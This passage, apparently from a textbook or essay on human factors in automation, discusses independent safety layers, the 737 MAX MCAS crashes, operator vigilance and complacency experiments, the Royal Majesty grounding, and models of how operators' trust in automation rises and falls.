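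The protection has to be independent of the ordinary controller as well as fast. Suppose pressure starts to rise dangerously once every ten years. An alarm with a good operator response might stop nine out of ten of these rises, which leaves one accident in 100 years. A separate automatic system that stops 99 of every 100 remaining cases brings this to one in 10,000 years. This calculation holds only if the two layers fail independently, and they won't if both rely on the same gauge and it sticks.

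Regulators use figures like these to limit how much safety a company may attribute to its operators. Under HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions in the Chemical, Oil & Gas, and Specialist Industries*, an alarm that reduces risk by a factor of up to 10 counts as a low-integrity safety function. If a company wants to claim a larger reduction for an alarm and the person answering it, the two together count as a safety instrumented system and must meet the standard for one. The guidance therefore allows some reliance on operators. An earlier HSE statement, quoted in Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, said more bluntly that a plant's ultimate safety should not depend on someone answering a control-system alarm.

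Nuclear practice is stricter still. *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions* describes a 1984 standard with simple timing rules for deciding, early in a design, whether operators or automatic systems may start safety equipment. According to the NRC notice, operators may put a plant in a safe condition, but their action is not a substitute for automatic protection of safety limits.

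Automatic layers fail too. At the Buncefield oil depot in England, a tank's level sensor failed, so the operator got no alarm. According to Akintoye and Harrow, the independent switch that should have shut off the flow then failed as well. The tank overflowed and the fuel exploded.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

An automatic system can also cause the hazard, and the crew must then understand the system well enough to stop it. Boeing gave the 737 MAX a flight-control function called MCAS, which tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was close to stalling. It acted without the pilots' approval and gave them no countdown or message, which puts it near the top of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. False sensor readings triggered it on two aircraft, which crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

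Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee, in its final report on the first crash (2019), found that MCAS relied on a single sensor and that the lack of guidance on MCAS in manuals and training made it harder for the crew to respond properly. The case is partly like that of the stuck steam gauge, but the refinery operator knows that the controller exists, whereas the crew had not been told about MCAS.

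The pilots could override MCAS by switching off the motor that moved the tail. Another crew had done this when the same fault occurred on the Indonesian aircraft's previous flight, and they landed safely. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond in this way. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests of the hazard had not included the alerts that a failed sensor would set off at the same time. The test pilots therefore had an easier fault to diagnose than the crews did.

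Pilots also had far less time to respond than refinery operators. The 2020 final report of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure described a Boeing test pilot who took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. Designers usually assumed that pilots would respond within 4 seconds.

Under the FAA's 2003 standard, automation should keep users informed of what it is doing and will do next, report its failures, and allow manual override. The standard applies to equipment the FAA itself acquires and did not bind Boeing. MCAS allowed manual override but did not meet the other two principles, and an override is of limited use to pilots who don't know what they are overriding. Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare two sensors, activate only once per event, and have limited enough authority that pilots can counter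 it with the control column alone.

### When a driverless car asks for help

Approval and veto both depend on a person watching the proposals. In driverless taxi services, by contrast, the car drives itself and contacts a person when it meets a situation its software cannot resolve.

*Fleet response* (2024) describes how Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service in several US cities, uses remote agents. A car facing an unclear lane closure can send a question to an agent, who sees the camera views and answers it or suggests a path. The car's software treats the answer as one more input, can reject it, and keeps control of the steering and brakes. Of the four stages, the person helps with analysis and decision, while the car handles information gathering and action. Transmission delay therefore matters much less than it would if the agent were steering.

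The agent has plenty of time to respond as long as the car can stop and wait, though stopping is more dangerous on a railway crossing than in a side street. The greater weakness is that the agent is consulted only when the software sends a request. If the software assigns high confidence to a wrong decision, it sends no request, and the agent has no chance to correct the error.

Requests can also arrive all at once. In an invented example, 40 cars each ask one question an hour and one agent needs 30 seconds per answer, so the agent is busy a third of the time. If a power cut makes every car ask every six minutes, the agent gets 400 questions an hour but can answer only 120. Something like this happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when a blackout put out the traffic lights. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes asked for confirmation. The company wrote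 in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that the spike in requests caused a backlog and added to congestion. Planning staff levels from average demand would have missed this problem.

### Can designers divide the work this way?

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, reject the premise of everything so far, that a designer can split the operator's job into pieces and assign each to the person or the machine. "MABA-MABA" is engineers' shorthand for lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". They argue that such lists cannot work because automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. They prefer to ask how people and automation can get along.

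The steam console partly supports them. Switching from manual to automatic control relieves the operator of moving the valve, but the operator then has to watch the controller, recognise when it is working from bad data, and judge when to switch it off. *The General Automation Level Allocation (GALA) Framework* says more generally that a high level of automation at the action stage can create a supervision task that a lower level would not have required. It adds that even experts can find it hard to tell the levels and types of automation apart.

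The FAA standard contains both views. It advises automating only what machines do well, which reflects the kind of list Dekker and Woods object to. It also warns against automating part of a sequence that people have practised until they perform it as a unit, because this brings no advantage and may worsen performance. Researchers who use the scales also have doubts. In a talk that the National Academies summarised, Cummings called levels of automation "a very frustrating topic" and cautioned against fixating on the numbers.

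Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens had anticipated part of the objection. In their 2000 paper, they argued that automation changes human work instead of simply replacing it, and conceded that the four stages overlap. They offered the stages as a simplified way to lay out the options, which designers would then judge by their effects on the people doing the job. This seems a fair defence of the scales as a design aid, because somebody still has to specify whether the fuel valve may move without approval, however much the operator's work changes later.

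This defence is weaker when the scales are used to predict how operators will perform. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to comments by the human-factors researcher David Kaber, agree with him that models based on human information processing may not describe what operators do in complex systems. They also point out that only four of the 18 studies behind the predictions included anyone other than students. Students who have just learned a simplified control task may well respond to automation as refinery operators do, but four studies provide little evidence about whether they do.

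## Watching automation that rarely fails

However designers divide the work, the operator still has to watch the automation and notice when it goes wrong. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) repeat the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 objection that companies install automation because it does a job more reliably than a person, then ask a person to check that it works. Experiments suggest that people monitor automation well for a short time when they have no other tasks, but few control rooms offer those conditions.

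### Why watching gets worse

During the Second World War, radar operators on patrol aircraft missed more submarines the longer they kept watch. Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem in the laboratory and published the results in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). People sat alone for two hours in front of a blank dial whose pointer moved one small step every second. About 12 times in each half hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer took a double step, and the watcher had to press a key. Watchers missed about 16 percent of the double steps in the first half hour and 26 percent in the second, and after that the rate hardly changed.

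People get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they watch for them, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Boredom only partly explains this decline, because people find such tasks hard work.

The steam operator's task is only partly like Mackworth's. A real fault usually leaves several traces and may set off an alarm, whereas a double step was gone in a second. But faults are much rarer than the signals in laboratory vigilance studies, which typically make up 2 to 5 percent of events. A refinery may go months without a stuck pressure sensor.

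Other tasks also compete with the display for the operator's attention. Answering the telephone, writing the shift log and starting a pump all bring visible results. Checking a pressure trend that the controller is holding at 40 bar almost never does, so it is the easiest task to postpone. In experiments with banks of dials, people look more at a pointer that is moving or close to its limit. A fault such as a sensor stuck at 39 bar is less likely to draw their attention, because the reading is steady and not near a limit.

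Young and Stanton, in *Attention and automation*, propose almost the opposite explanation. In their theory, a person's capacity for attention shrinks when the workload is low, so the operator has less attention available when something happens. Relieving the operator of other tasks should therefore improve monitoring if competition from those tasks is the main problem, but worsen it if underload is.

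### The 1993 experiment

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) compared monitoring with and without other tasks. The 40 participants used a simple flight simulation on a personal computer. In the main experiment, each person had to keep a drifting marker on target by hand, manage the fuel in a set of tanks, and watch automated engine gauges, all at the same time. The automation normally detected and corrected gauge faults, but when it failed to, the person was supposed to notice and respond.

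*The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction* (Prinzel, 2002) describes an experiment in which gauges went wrong 16 times every ten minutes. The automation dealt with 14 of the 16 faults (87.5 percent) for one group and 9 (56.25 percent) for another. For the remaining participants, it switched between the two levels every ten minutes. Everyone worked for four 30-minute sessions.

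| Condition | Automation failures that people caught |
|---|---|
| Three tasks, constant reliability | 33% |
| Three tasks, varying reliability | 82% |
| Monitoring only | About 97% |

The difference between constant and varying reliability appeared after about 20 minutes. When monitoring was the only task, it made no difference whether reliability was constant or varied. These results fit competition for attention much better than underload, since the people with the least to do performed best. They are a weak test of underload, though, because a gauge that goes wrong about every 40 seconds keeps a person fairly busy.

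Participants did about equally badly whether the automation's constant level of reliability was high or low. People who had watched it miss seven faults in every 16 are unlikely to have thought it excellent, yet they still missed most of its failures. Prinzel reports that Parasuraman and colleagues therefore attributed the poor performance to the automation's consistency rather than its level of reliability.

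The detection rates also affect how well the person and the automation did together. At a constant 87.5 percent, the automation corrects 14 faults out of 16 and the person catches a third of the other two, for a total of 14.7. Automation that alternates between the two levels corrects only 11.5 on average, but the person catches 82 percent of the rest, for a total of 15.2. So the less reliable automation gave a slightly better joint result, if the 33 percent holds for the high-reliability group alone. This doesn't justify making a good controller worse. Industrial automation corrects far more than 14 faults in 16, and at that level, extra failures would add more missed faults than a more alert operator could make up for.

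### Does the effect hold elsewhere?

An earlier experiment had found no such effect. Thackray and Touchstone (1989) gave people a two-hour simulated air traffic control task, with or without an automated aid that advised them on how to prevent collisions. The aid failed once early and once late. If people had grown complacent, they should have handled the late failure worse. According to Prinzel, those with the aid were slower to respond to the early failure but faster to respond to the late one.

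Parasuraman and colleagues attributed this to the short session and to people having only one task. The session length is an unconvincing reason, because Thackray and Touchstone's session lasted two hours and the effect Parasuraman and colleagues found took only 20 minutes to appear. The single task is a better reason, since it agrees with the 97 percent in the Parasuraman experiment.

Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997) moved the gauges to the centre of the screen, because participants in the 1993 experiment might have been looking at the wrong part of it. The study compared constant 87.5 percent reliability with alternating reliability. People still monitored poorly when reliability was constant, so centring the gauges was not enough to fix the problem.

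The automation in all these experiments failed unrealistically often. Even the more reliable version in the 1993 study failed twice every ten minutes, and an operator would switch off a steam controller that did that. Frequent failures give people practice at detecting them and a reason to keep looking, and in vigilance experiments people generally detect a smaller share of signals when signals are rarer. The laboratory figures therefore probably understate the share of failures that people miss when automation is reliable. However, real operators know their process, have more at stake, and often get several signs of the same fault, which makes them less likely to miss a failure.

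Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, made conditions more realistic by having the automation fail only once per session. Under multiple-task load, more people missed the failure, and they were more likely to miss it in the last ten minutes of the half-hour session than in the first ten. A refinery would accept far fewer failures than one per half hour, but the effect persisted as failures became rarer.

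De Waard and colleagues (1999) studied the problem in a driving simulator. Twenty people rode in an automated car, in some conditions following other cars at a gap of only a quarter of a second. In the emergency condition, the automation failed and drivers had to take over speed control to avoid coming uncomfortably close to the vehicle ahead, but only half did. The researchers took this as support for complacency. However, participants afterwards rated this condition the riskiest, so some of those who didn't act may have seen the gap closing and expected the car to deal with it.

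Most of these participants were not professionals, so the results may not apply to experts. The student studies behind the predictions about levels of automation raise the same doubt, but the evidence here is better. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that the effect occurs in both experts and novices when manual tasks compete with the automated one, and that simple practice does not remove it. They found that attention plays a central part both in this effect and in automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid when it is wrong or to miss what it does not report.

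People also differ in how confident they are in their own ability to monitor automation. Prinzel found that this confidence reduced complacency but also limited how people used automation to manage their workload. For example, a pilot who checks everything personally has less time for the rest of the job.

### How often should an operator look?

Complacency means checking automation less often than the situation warrants, so that the operator misses failures or finds them late. Moray and Inagaki (2000), in *Attention and complacency*, pointed out that to judge whether an operator was complacent, one must first work out how often an ideal operator would have checked. Because a person can look at only one thing at a time, even the best possible pattern of checks will miss some failures, so a missed failure does not prove complacency.

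A simple model shows what such a standard might look like. Suppose each check costs $c$ in time taken from other work, failures arrive at random at an average rate $\lambda$ per minute, and a failure loses $L$ per minute until somebody notices it. An operator who checks every $T$ minutes, and always recognises a failure when looking, finds it after $T/2$ minutes on average. The cost per minute is

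$$\frac{c}{T} + \frac{\lambda L T}{2}$$

and it is lowest when

$$T^* = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{\lambda L}}$$

Say a check costs 1 dollar and an unnoticed failure loses 30 dollars a minute. (These figures are invented.) The best interval then depends on how often the automation fails:

| Average time between failures | Best time between checks |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes, as in the 1993 experiment at high reliability | 35 seconds |
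| 1,000 hours | 63 minutes |
| 100,000 hours | 10.5 hours |

In the last row, an operator following the best policy could finish an eight-hour shift without checking once. In the middle row, the best policy leaves a failure unnoticed for half an hour on average. An investigator who learned only that the operator had not looked for 50 minutes might well mistake that for complacency.

The answer changes if harm comes suddenly. Suppose a failure does no damage if the operator finds it within four minutes but causes an accident after that. An operator who checks every $T$ minutes, with $T$ longer than four, catches a fraction $4/T$ of the failures in time. The total cost is then lowest if the operator checks either every four minutes or not at all. With one failure per 1,000 hours and a 1-dollar check, checking is worthwhile if the accident would cost more than 15,000 dollars, as a burst steam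 pipe surely would. The operator would then make 120 checks in an eight-hour shift and find nothing in nearly all of them. Mackworth's results give little reason to expect anyone to keep that up, and a second sensor with its own alarm would do the job better.

Bagheri and Jamieson applied this kind of reasoning to the 1993 task. They repeated the experiment with eye tracking and again found poor detection under constant, highly reliable automation. Telling participants which conditions affected the automation's reliability improved detection. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention between the tasks and calculated which had the lowest. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than the others, but their efficiency increased over time, whereas growing complacency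 should have reduced it.

In their model, the best pattern of looking was the same at every level of reliability, whereas in the formula above the interval depends on the failure rate. What counts as optimal checking thus depends on which costs and events the modeller includes. A claim of complacency is therefore only as sound as the model of the ideal operator behind it, though this does not make Moray and Inagaki wrong.

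### An explanation or a label?

The early definitions of complacency described an attitude, which an investigator cannot observe after a crash. Prinzel quotes two of these definitions. The human-factors researcher Earl Wiener called complacency a psychological state with "a low index of suspicion". The coding manual for an American system of confidential aviation incident reports refers to "self-satisfaction" that may lead to non-vigilance.

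Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, used complacency as their main example of an everyday idea that researchers mistake for a scientific one. They argued that the term replaces one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts, that it cannot be falsified, and that people apply it to situations it was never meant to cover.

The most serious objection to complacency as an explanation is that it cannot be falsified. Suppose a crew misses a warning light and an investigator says they were complacent. If the only evidence of complacency is the missed light, the explanation adds nothing to the event it is supposed to explain. If the crew had seen the light, they would have counted as vigilant, so no outcome could have counted against the idea.

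In 2008, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied to this paper and to Dekker and Woods's paper attacking lists of what people and machines do best. They defended situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation as constructs supported by a large body of experiments. They argued that researchers can measure these constructs through behaviour, physiology and questionnaires, and can distinguish them from performance.

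The claim that steady automation and competing tasks reduce detection of failures can be tested, which answers part of the criticism. In the 1993 experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues compared groups that differed in the pattern of automation failures, and predicted which would miss more failures. That prediction could have been wrong, as a similar one was in Thackray and Touchstone's study.

The same experiment gives much less support to the idea that self-satisfaction was the cause. It measured which failures people caught, not how they felt, and the group with the poor automation had little reason to feel self-satisfied. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a computer simulation, built from simple connected units, that reproduces the basic effect, the influence of varying reliability and task complexity, and the benefit of handing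 control back to the operator at intervals. The simulated units have no attitudes, so the pattern can occur without self-satisfaction.

The two sides agree more on this point than their tone suggests. Dekker and Hollnagel proposed that researchers focus less on uncertain states of mind and more on characteristics of performance. Defining complacency by how often the operator checks the automation roughly follows that proposal. The two sides still disagree about whether anyone should use the word after an accident, when the ideal rate of checking is seldom known.

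Dekker and Hollnagel widened their criticism in their 2024 paper, objecting to treating people as unreliable components at all. They argue that systems mostly work because people vary what they do to fill the gaps between the design and the real situation, and that attempts to remove this variability make things worse. Their argument usefully corrects studies that count only misses, but designers can't use it to estimate how often a person will notice a failed sensor.

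### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston at about noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. The following night it ran onto a shoal near Nantucket Island, 17 nautical miles from where its officers believed it was. Nobody was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The fullest account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

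The ship's autopilot followed a programmed track using positions from a GPS receiver. About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the GPS antenna came loose, for reasons the NTSB could not establish. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the position from compass heading and speed. It gave a one-second series of chirps and showed the codes "SOL" and "DR" on a small display. The autopilot did not detect the change and stopped correcting for wind and current, which slowly pushed the ship westward.

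The autopilot had an alarm that should have caught this. It sounded loudly if the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres from the autopilot's own dead-reckoning estimate. But once the receiver was using dead reckoning too, both estimates came from the same compass and speed log, so they agreed almost perfectly even though both were wrong.

The officers plotted the ship's position on a chart every hour as a check, but took the positions from the GPS. For roughly 34 hours nobody discovered the error, although there were several opportunities:

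| Time | Sign of trouble | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June, about 12:52 | Chirps, then "SOL" and "DR" on the display | Nobody noticed until after the grounding |
| 10 June, 18:45 | Radar showed an object where the officers expected an entrance buoy, but glare hid it from view | The chief officer assumed it was the right buoy |
| About 20:30 | Lookouts reported a yellow light, then high red lights | The second officer took no action |
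| By 21:45 | The next buoy had not appeared | The second officer told the captain he had seen it |
| After 22:10 | A lookout reported blue and white water ahead | The second officer took no action |

The ship grounded at 22:25. A depth alarm could have given up to 40 minutes' warning, but it was still at its harbour setting of zero.

Past experience helps explain why the officers ignored the display. The GPS had often lost its signal for a few minutes, and each time the map on the radar screen jumped about and the loud alarm usually sounded. The crew had worked out by trial and error which mode to select before silencing the alarm, a good example of the adaptation that Hollnagel and Dekker value. But these episodes also taught them to expect obvious signs of GPS trouble. According to the NTSB, the officers had come to rely solely on the alarm, which was meant to be a backup. On this voyage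 the position never jumped, so the alarm did not sound.

The 1993 experiment fits this accident only loosely. The NTSB cites it as evidence that people are poor monitors of automated systems, but participants who only had to monitor caught about 97 percent of failures. The *Royal Majesty*'s officers were on a quiet watch in clear weather, and nothing in the report suggests that other tasks were overloading them. The second officer later heard the lookouts' reports but trusted a convincing map over them, so the officers' later mistakes were not failures to look either.

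The NTSB's statement of probable cause begins with the officers' "overreliance" on the bridge's automated features. Dekker and Hollnagel could fairly object that this is another label. The rest of the statement is more useful because each cause it lists suggests something to change. It cites poor training, flaws in the design of the system and its procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on the signs. One such change would be to connect the GPS receiver's spare alarm output, which the ship had never used.

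Moray and Inagaki's test still applies, because the ship had an independent source of position in Loran-C, a radio system that uses stations on land. Loran-C showed the correct position at the grounding site. If the GPS error grew steadily, it increased by about half a mile an hour. The two systems normally differed by up to a mile near Bermuda, so comparing them would have revealed a suspicious difference within several hours. The chief officer testified that he compared them at 17:00 and 18:00 on the second day and found a difference of about a mile. That is hard to reconcile with an error that should by then have been about 14 miles. The NTSB concluded that the officers were not deliberately cross-checking.

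Suppose comparing the ship's position with a second source takes one minute and an officer's time costs 50 dollars an hour. Comparing every hour for a year would cost about 7,300 dollars. The checks would pay for themselves if they prevented one 7-million-dollar grounding in roughly 960 years of sailing, even without counting the danger to the people on board, so checking rarely was not rational here. The company's instructions told officers to check the ship's position at least every 30 minutes, but did not tell them to use a second source.

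## How operators come to trust automation

The second officer of the *Royal Majesty* trusted a map that had stopped showing the ship's true position. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake by rejecting automatic controllers that could have helped them. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) treats both as the same kind of failure, in which people's trust did not match what the automation could do.

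### Trust and reliance

Lee and See define trust as an attitude that the automation will help achieve a goal in a situation that involves both uncertainty and vulnerability. A steam operator who leaves the controller in charge is vulnerable because the pipe could burst, and uncertain because nobody can check every correction the controller makes.

Lee and See place trust, which is an attitude, and reliance, which is a behaviour, in a chain that runs from beliefs to attitude to intention to action. For example, an operator who has seen the controller cope with dozens of production changes (belief) may feel confident in it (attitude), plan to leave it on during the next change (intention) and then do so (action).

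Operators' trust in automation does not always match their reliance on it. An operator may trust an automatic start-up sequence but have no time to set it up. Another may distrust the pressure controller but leave it on because alarms from two other units need attention. A log of the control settings would show that only the second operator relied on automation, although only the first trusted it.

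### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information on which people base their trust in automation. Performance is what the automation does and has done. At the steam console, that might be six months of keeping the pressure between 38 and 42 bar. Process is how the automation works. The operator may know, for example, that the controller keeps opening the fuel valve while the measured pressure is low. Purpose is what the designers built the automation for, such as steady running but not starting a cold boiler.

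The basis of an operator's trust can affect whether they notice a stuck sensor. An operator who trusts the controller only because of its good record has no reason to doubt it when the pressure reading sticks at 39 bar. One who understands the process knows that more fuel should raise the pressure, and may wonder why the valve keeps opening while the reading stays the same.

People may not think of performance, process and purpose separately. In *Development of a Chinese Human-Automation Trust Scale*, a 2024 questionnaire study, people rated their initial trust in driving automation. Their answers about performance and process formed a single dimension, while their answers about purpose formed a separate one. This may be because people who have barely used a system know little about its record or how it works.

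Purpose is also the basis of trust between people that applies least well to automation. A controller has no intentions, so the operator can only judge its designers' intentions. Lee and See add that people may still attribute motives to machines with human characteristics such as speech, which is relevant to conversational assistants.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Calibration is the match between an operator's trust and what the automation can do. Operators who trust automation more than its abilities warrant (overtrust) may use it where it will fail, and those who trust it less than its abilities warrant (distrust) may reject it where it would help.

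Suppose three boilers have controllers that cope with 99, 90 and 60 percent of production changes, and an operator rates their trust in them at 82, 80 and 78 out of 100. The average rating, 80, is close to the average success rate of 83, but the operator trusts the best controller too little and the worst too much. Lee and See call this poor resolution, meaning that large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust.

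Specificity describes how narrowly trust applies. An operator with high functional specificity can distrust the third boiler's controller without doubting the other two. An operator with high temporal specificity trusts even the best controller less during a cold start, which it handles badly, and more once the boiler is warm.

Calibration has become the usual aim of research on trust, but Chiou and Lee (2023) argue in *Trusting Automation* that this focus neglects the relationship between people and increasingly capable automation.

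### The milk plant

Much of the experimental evidence comes from a simulated dairy. Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, rebuilt the version that Muir and Moray had used. Raw milk flows from a vat through a pump to a heater. Milk that leaves the heater at 70 to 85 °C counts as pasteurised. Cooler milk returns to the vat, and hotter milk burns and is wasted. The operator adjusts the heater by hand but can either set the pump or leave it on automatic. The goal is to pasteurise as much milk as possible without emptying the vat.

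The experimenters can make the pump or its display inaccurate. In Jieun Lee's copy of the design, the pump ran exactly as commanded, 10 percent too fast, or at a rate that varied randomly around the command. The display was accurate, 10 percent too high, or wrong by a random amount. Each operator worked with all nine combinations.

In *Trust in automation. Part II*, Muir and Moray (1996) found that operators based their trust mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence lowered their trust, even if it did not affect the plant's output. Operators who distrusted one function of a pump also came to distrust its other function, but not independent components. They used automation they trusted and monitored it less, and preferred manual control when they distrusted it.

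Trust depended on a fault's predictability as well as its size. Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large constant one. This is reasonable, since an operator can compensate for a pump that always runs 10 percent fast.

The replication only partly reproduced the original results. Jieun Lee recruited 12 students and analysed nine, because the other three let the plant crash. Average trust was 83 out of 100 with the accurate display and 75 with the one that had random errors, but errors in the pump itself had no clear overall effect on trust.

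The two studies also differ on how trust develops. Muir had predicted that operators would first judge whether a machine was predictable, then whether they could depend on it, and only later have faith that it would cope with new situations. Muir and Moray found the reverse order. Lee and See suggest that this is because a new operator has read what the machine is for but has not yet seen it work. In Jieun Lee's replication, dependability was the best predictor of overall trust at every stage. However, the replication had only nine participants and the three ratings were closely related, so a small change in the data could change which one predicted trust best.

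### How trust falls and recovers

Lee and Moray (1992) used the same kind of plant to study how trust changes over time. As Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) describe in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, participants ran two pumps and a heater, each on manual or automatic control, for 60 trials over three days. They rated their trust after every trial. A pump failed to respond accurately on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose slightly while the pump worked and fell sharply after each fault.

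In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, John Lee (1992) found that the effects of both brief and continuing faults on operators' trust spread over several trials. After a brief fault, trust fell and then recovered. With a continuing fault, it fell until operators understood the problem and learned to work around it.

In Lee and Moray's experiment, trust never fully returned to its earlier level, whereas some later driving studies found complete recovery. Jieun Lee cites one from 2019 in which a car occasionally asked the driver to take over. Trust dipped after the request, then resumed rising as the automation drove without errors. A takeover request warns the driver, so it may be easier to forgive than a pump that malfunctions without warning.

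### Trust against self-confidence

An operator who doubts the controller still needs a reason to think manual control would be better. Lee and Moray therefore compared trust with self-confidence, the operator's belief in their ability to do the job by hand. Yang and colleagues summarise the finding by saying that people use the automation when their trust in it exceeds their self-confidence, and take manual control when self-confidence is higher.

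Self-confidence was also linked to reliance on automation in studies outside the dairy. Lee and See describe a navigation aid whose errors reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a familiar city, where they were confident they could find their own way. In another study, students were more self-confident than professional pilots and less inclined to hand tasks to automation.

Self-confidence can be miscalibrated too. In one experiment that Lee and See cite, people had more confidence in themselves than in an automated aid that performed exactly as well as they did. Suppose the steam controller can handle 90 percent of production changes and the operator can handle 80 percent. An operator who correctly trusts the controller to handle 90 percent but believes they can handle 95 percent themselves will take over and do worse.

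The rule may apply less strongly when the alternative is another person. In *The dynamics of trust* (Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan, 2000), people could hand over a pump in a simulated dairy either to an automatic controller or to what they believed was a human colleague. The same controller ran the pump in both cases. Trust was related to delegation in both, but more weakly with the supposed colleague. Lee and See suggest that people feel they share responsibility with a colleague but keep all of it when they delegate to a machine.

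### A simple model of trust over time

A short equation reproduces much of this behaviour:

$$T(t+1) = T(t) + k\,\bigl(P(t) - T(t)\bigr)$$

Here $T$ is trust on a scale from 0 to 100, $P$ is the performance the operator has just observed, and $k$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the latest experience counts. We can use a larger $k$ after failures to make trust easier to lose than to gain.

Suppose a shift scores 100 if the steam controller works and 0 if it fails, and $k$ is 0.1 after a success and 0.3 after a failure.

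| Shift | Controller | Trust before | Change | Trust after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Works | 80.0 | 0.1 × (100 − 80.0) = +2.0 | 82.0 |
| 2 | Fails | 82.0 | 0.3 × (0 − 82.0) = −24.6 | 57.4 |
| 3 | Works | 57.4 | 0.1 × (100 − 57.4) = +4.3 | 61.7 |
| 4 | Works | 61.7 | 0.1 × (100 − 61.7) = +3.8 | 65.5 |

It takes nine good shifts in a row to bring trust back above 82.

Adding self-confidence makes a larger difference. An operator with a self-confidence of 50 leaves the controller on after the failure, sees it work and regains trust. An operator with a self-confidence of 70 switches to manual and can no longer see the controller work, so trust stays at 57.4 and the operator never switches back, even though four good shifts would have raised trust above 70. Two operators with the same trust can therefore end up at opposite extremes after one failure. Lee and See suggest that this kind of feedback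 may explain why some operators settle on fully manual control and others on fully automatic. They also note that people can observe automation that only supplies information even when they aren't relying on it, which makes distrust of it easier to correct.

The larger $k$ after failures also has a long-term cost. If the controller works in a fraction $R$ of shifts and the operator always leaves it on, trust settles around the level where average rises and falls balance:

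$$T^* = \frac{100\,R}{R + r\,(1-R)}$$

where $r$ is the failure $k$ divided by the success $k$. With equal values, a controller that works 90 percent of the time ends up with a trust of 90. With $r$ at 3, as in the table, trust settles around 75. In this model, a person who reacts more strongly to failures never becomes well calibrated, however long they use the controller, unless it is perfect.

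### Do failures really count for more?

Yang and colleagues measured trust after each of many successes and failures. Their 75 participants looked at 150 pictures, then chose 40 times which of two pictures they had seen before. After each first answer, an automated aid gave a recommendation, and participants could change their answer. The aid was right 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time, depending on the group.

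When wrong advice led participants to abandon a correct answer, their trust fell by 5.0 points on average. It fell by 3.7 points when they kept the correct answer. Correct advice raised trust by only 1.2 to 1.9 points on average, and it raised trust more among participants whose own first answer had been wrong.

Most of the difference in these figures would appear even if $k$ were no larger after failures than after successes. At a trust of 70, roughly the average at the end of the experiment, trust can fall by 70 points but rise by only 30, so the same $k$ would make each fall 2.3 times as large as each rise. In Yang and colleagues' two matched comparisons, the falls were 2.6 and 3.1 times as large as the rises. This implies that $k$ was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as large after failures, well below the threefold difference in the illustration.

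Another experiment is harder to reconcile with the equation. Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues (2024) had people identify the dominant colour in a display, using recommendations from an aid whose reliability changed over 300 trials. *Most people don't trust automation*, a Dalhousie University blog post that appears to describe the same work, reports that trust kept dropping even as the aid's reliability rose from 50 to 100 percent. In the equation, trust must rise once the aid is nearly always right. Perhaps people make up their minds early and then give new evidence less weight, in which case $k$ would shrink over time.

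### The switched model of 2025

Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, fitted a more flexible equation to data from 51 participants. Each supervised a group of simulated robots searching for 30 survivors, chose how widely the robots should spread out, and did subtraction problems on the side. Participants reported changes in their trust in steps of 5 percentage points. In simplified notation, the model is

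$$T(t+1) = A\,T(t) + B\,P(t) + G$$

$P$ is now the recent rate of finding survivors minus a benchmark based on the longer-term rate, so it is negative when the robots do worse than expected. The model is "switched" because it uses one set of coefficients when $P$ is negative and another when it is not. Additional sets of coefficients keep trust between 0 and 100.

The simple equation is the special case in which $A$ is $1-k$, $B$ is $k$ and $G$ is zero. A single number there sets both how quickly old trust fades and how strongly new performance counts. Williams and colleagues let the data set these separately and found three groups of people:

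| Group | Share | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | 59.2% | Old trust faded about equally fast in good and bad periods |
| Pessimistic | 32.6% | Quick to lose trust, slow to gain it |
| Optimistic | 8.2% | Quick to gain trust, slow to lose it |

The familiar claim that trust is easy to lose and hard to win clearly fits about a third of these people. It also partly fits the ambivalent group, because performance had a larger coefficient in bad periods (24.2) than in good ones (8.9). The optimistic group has only about four people.

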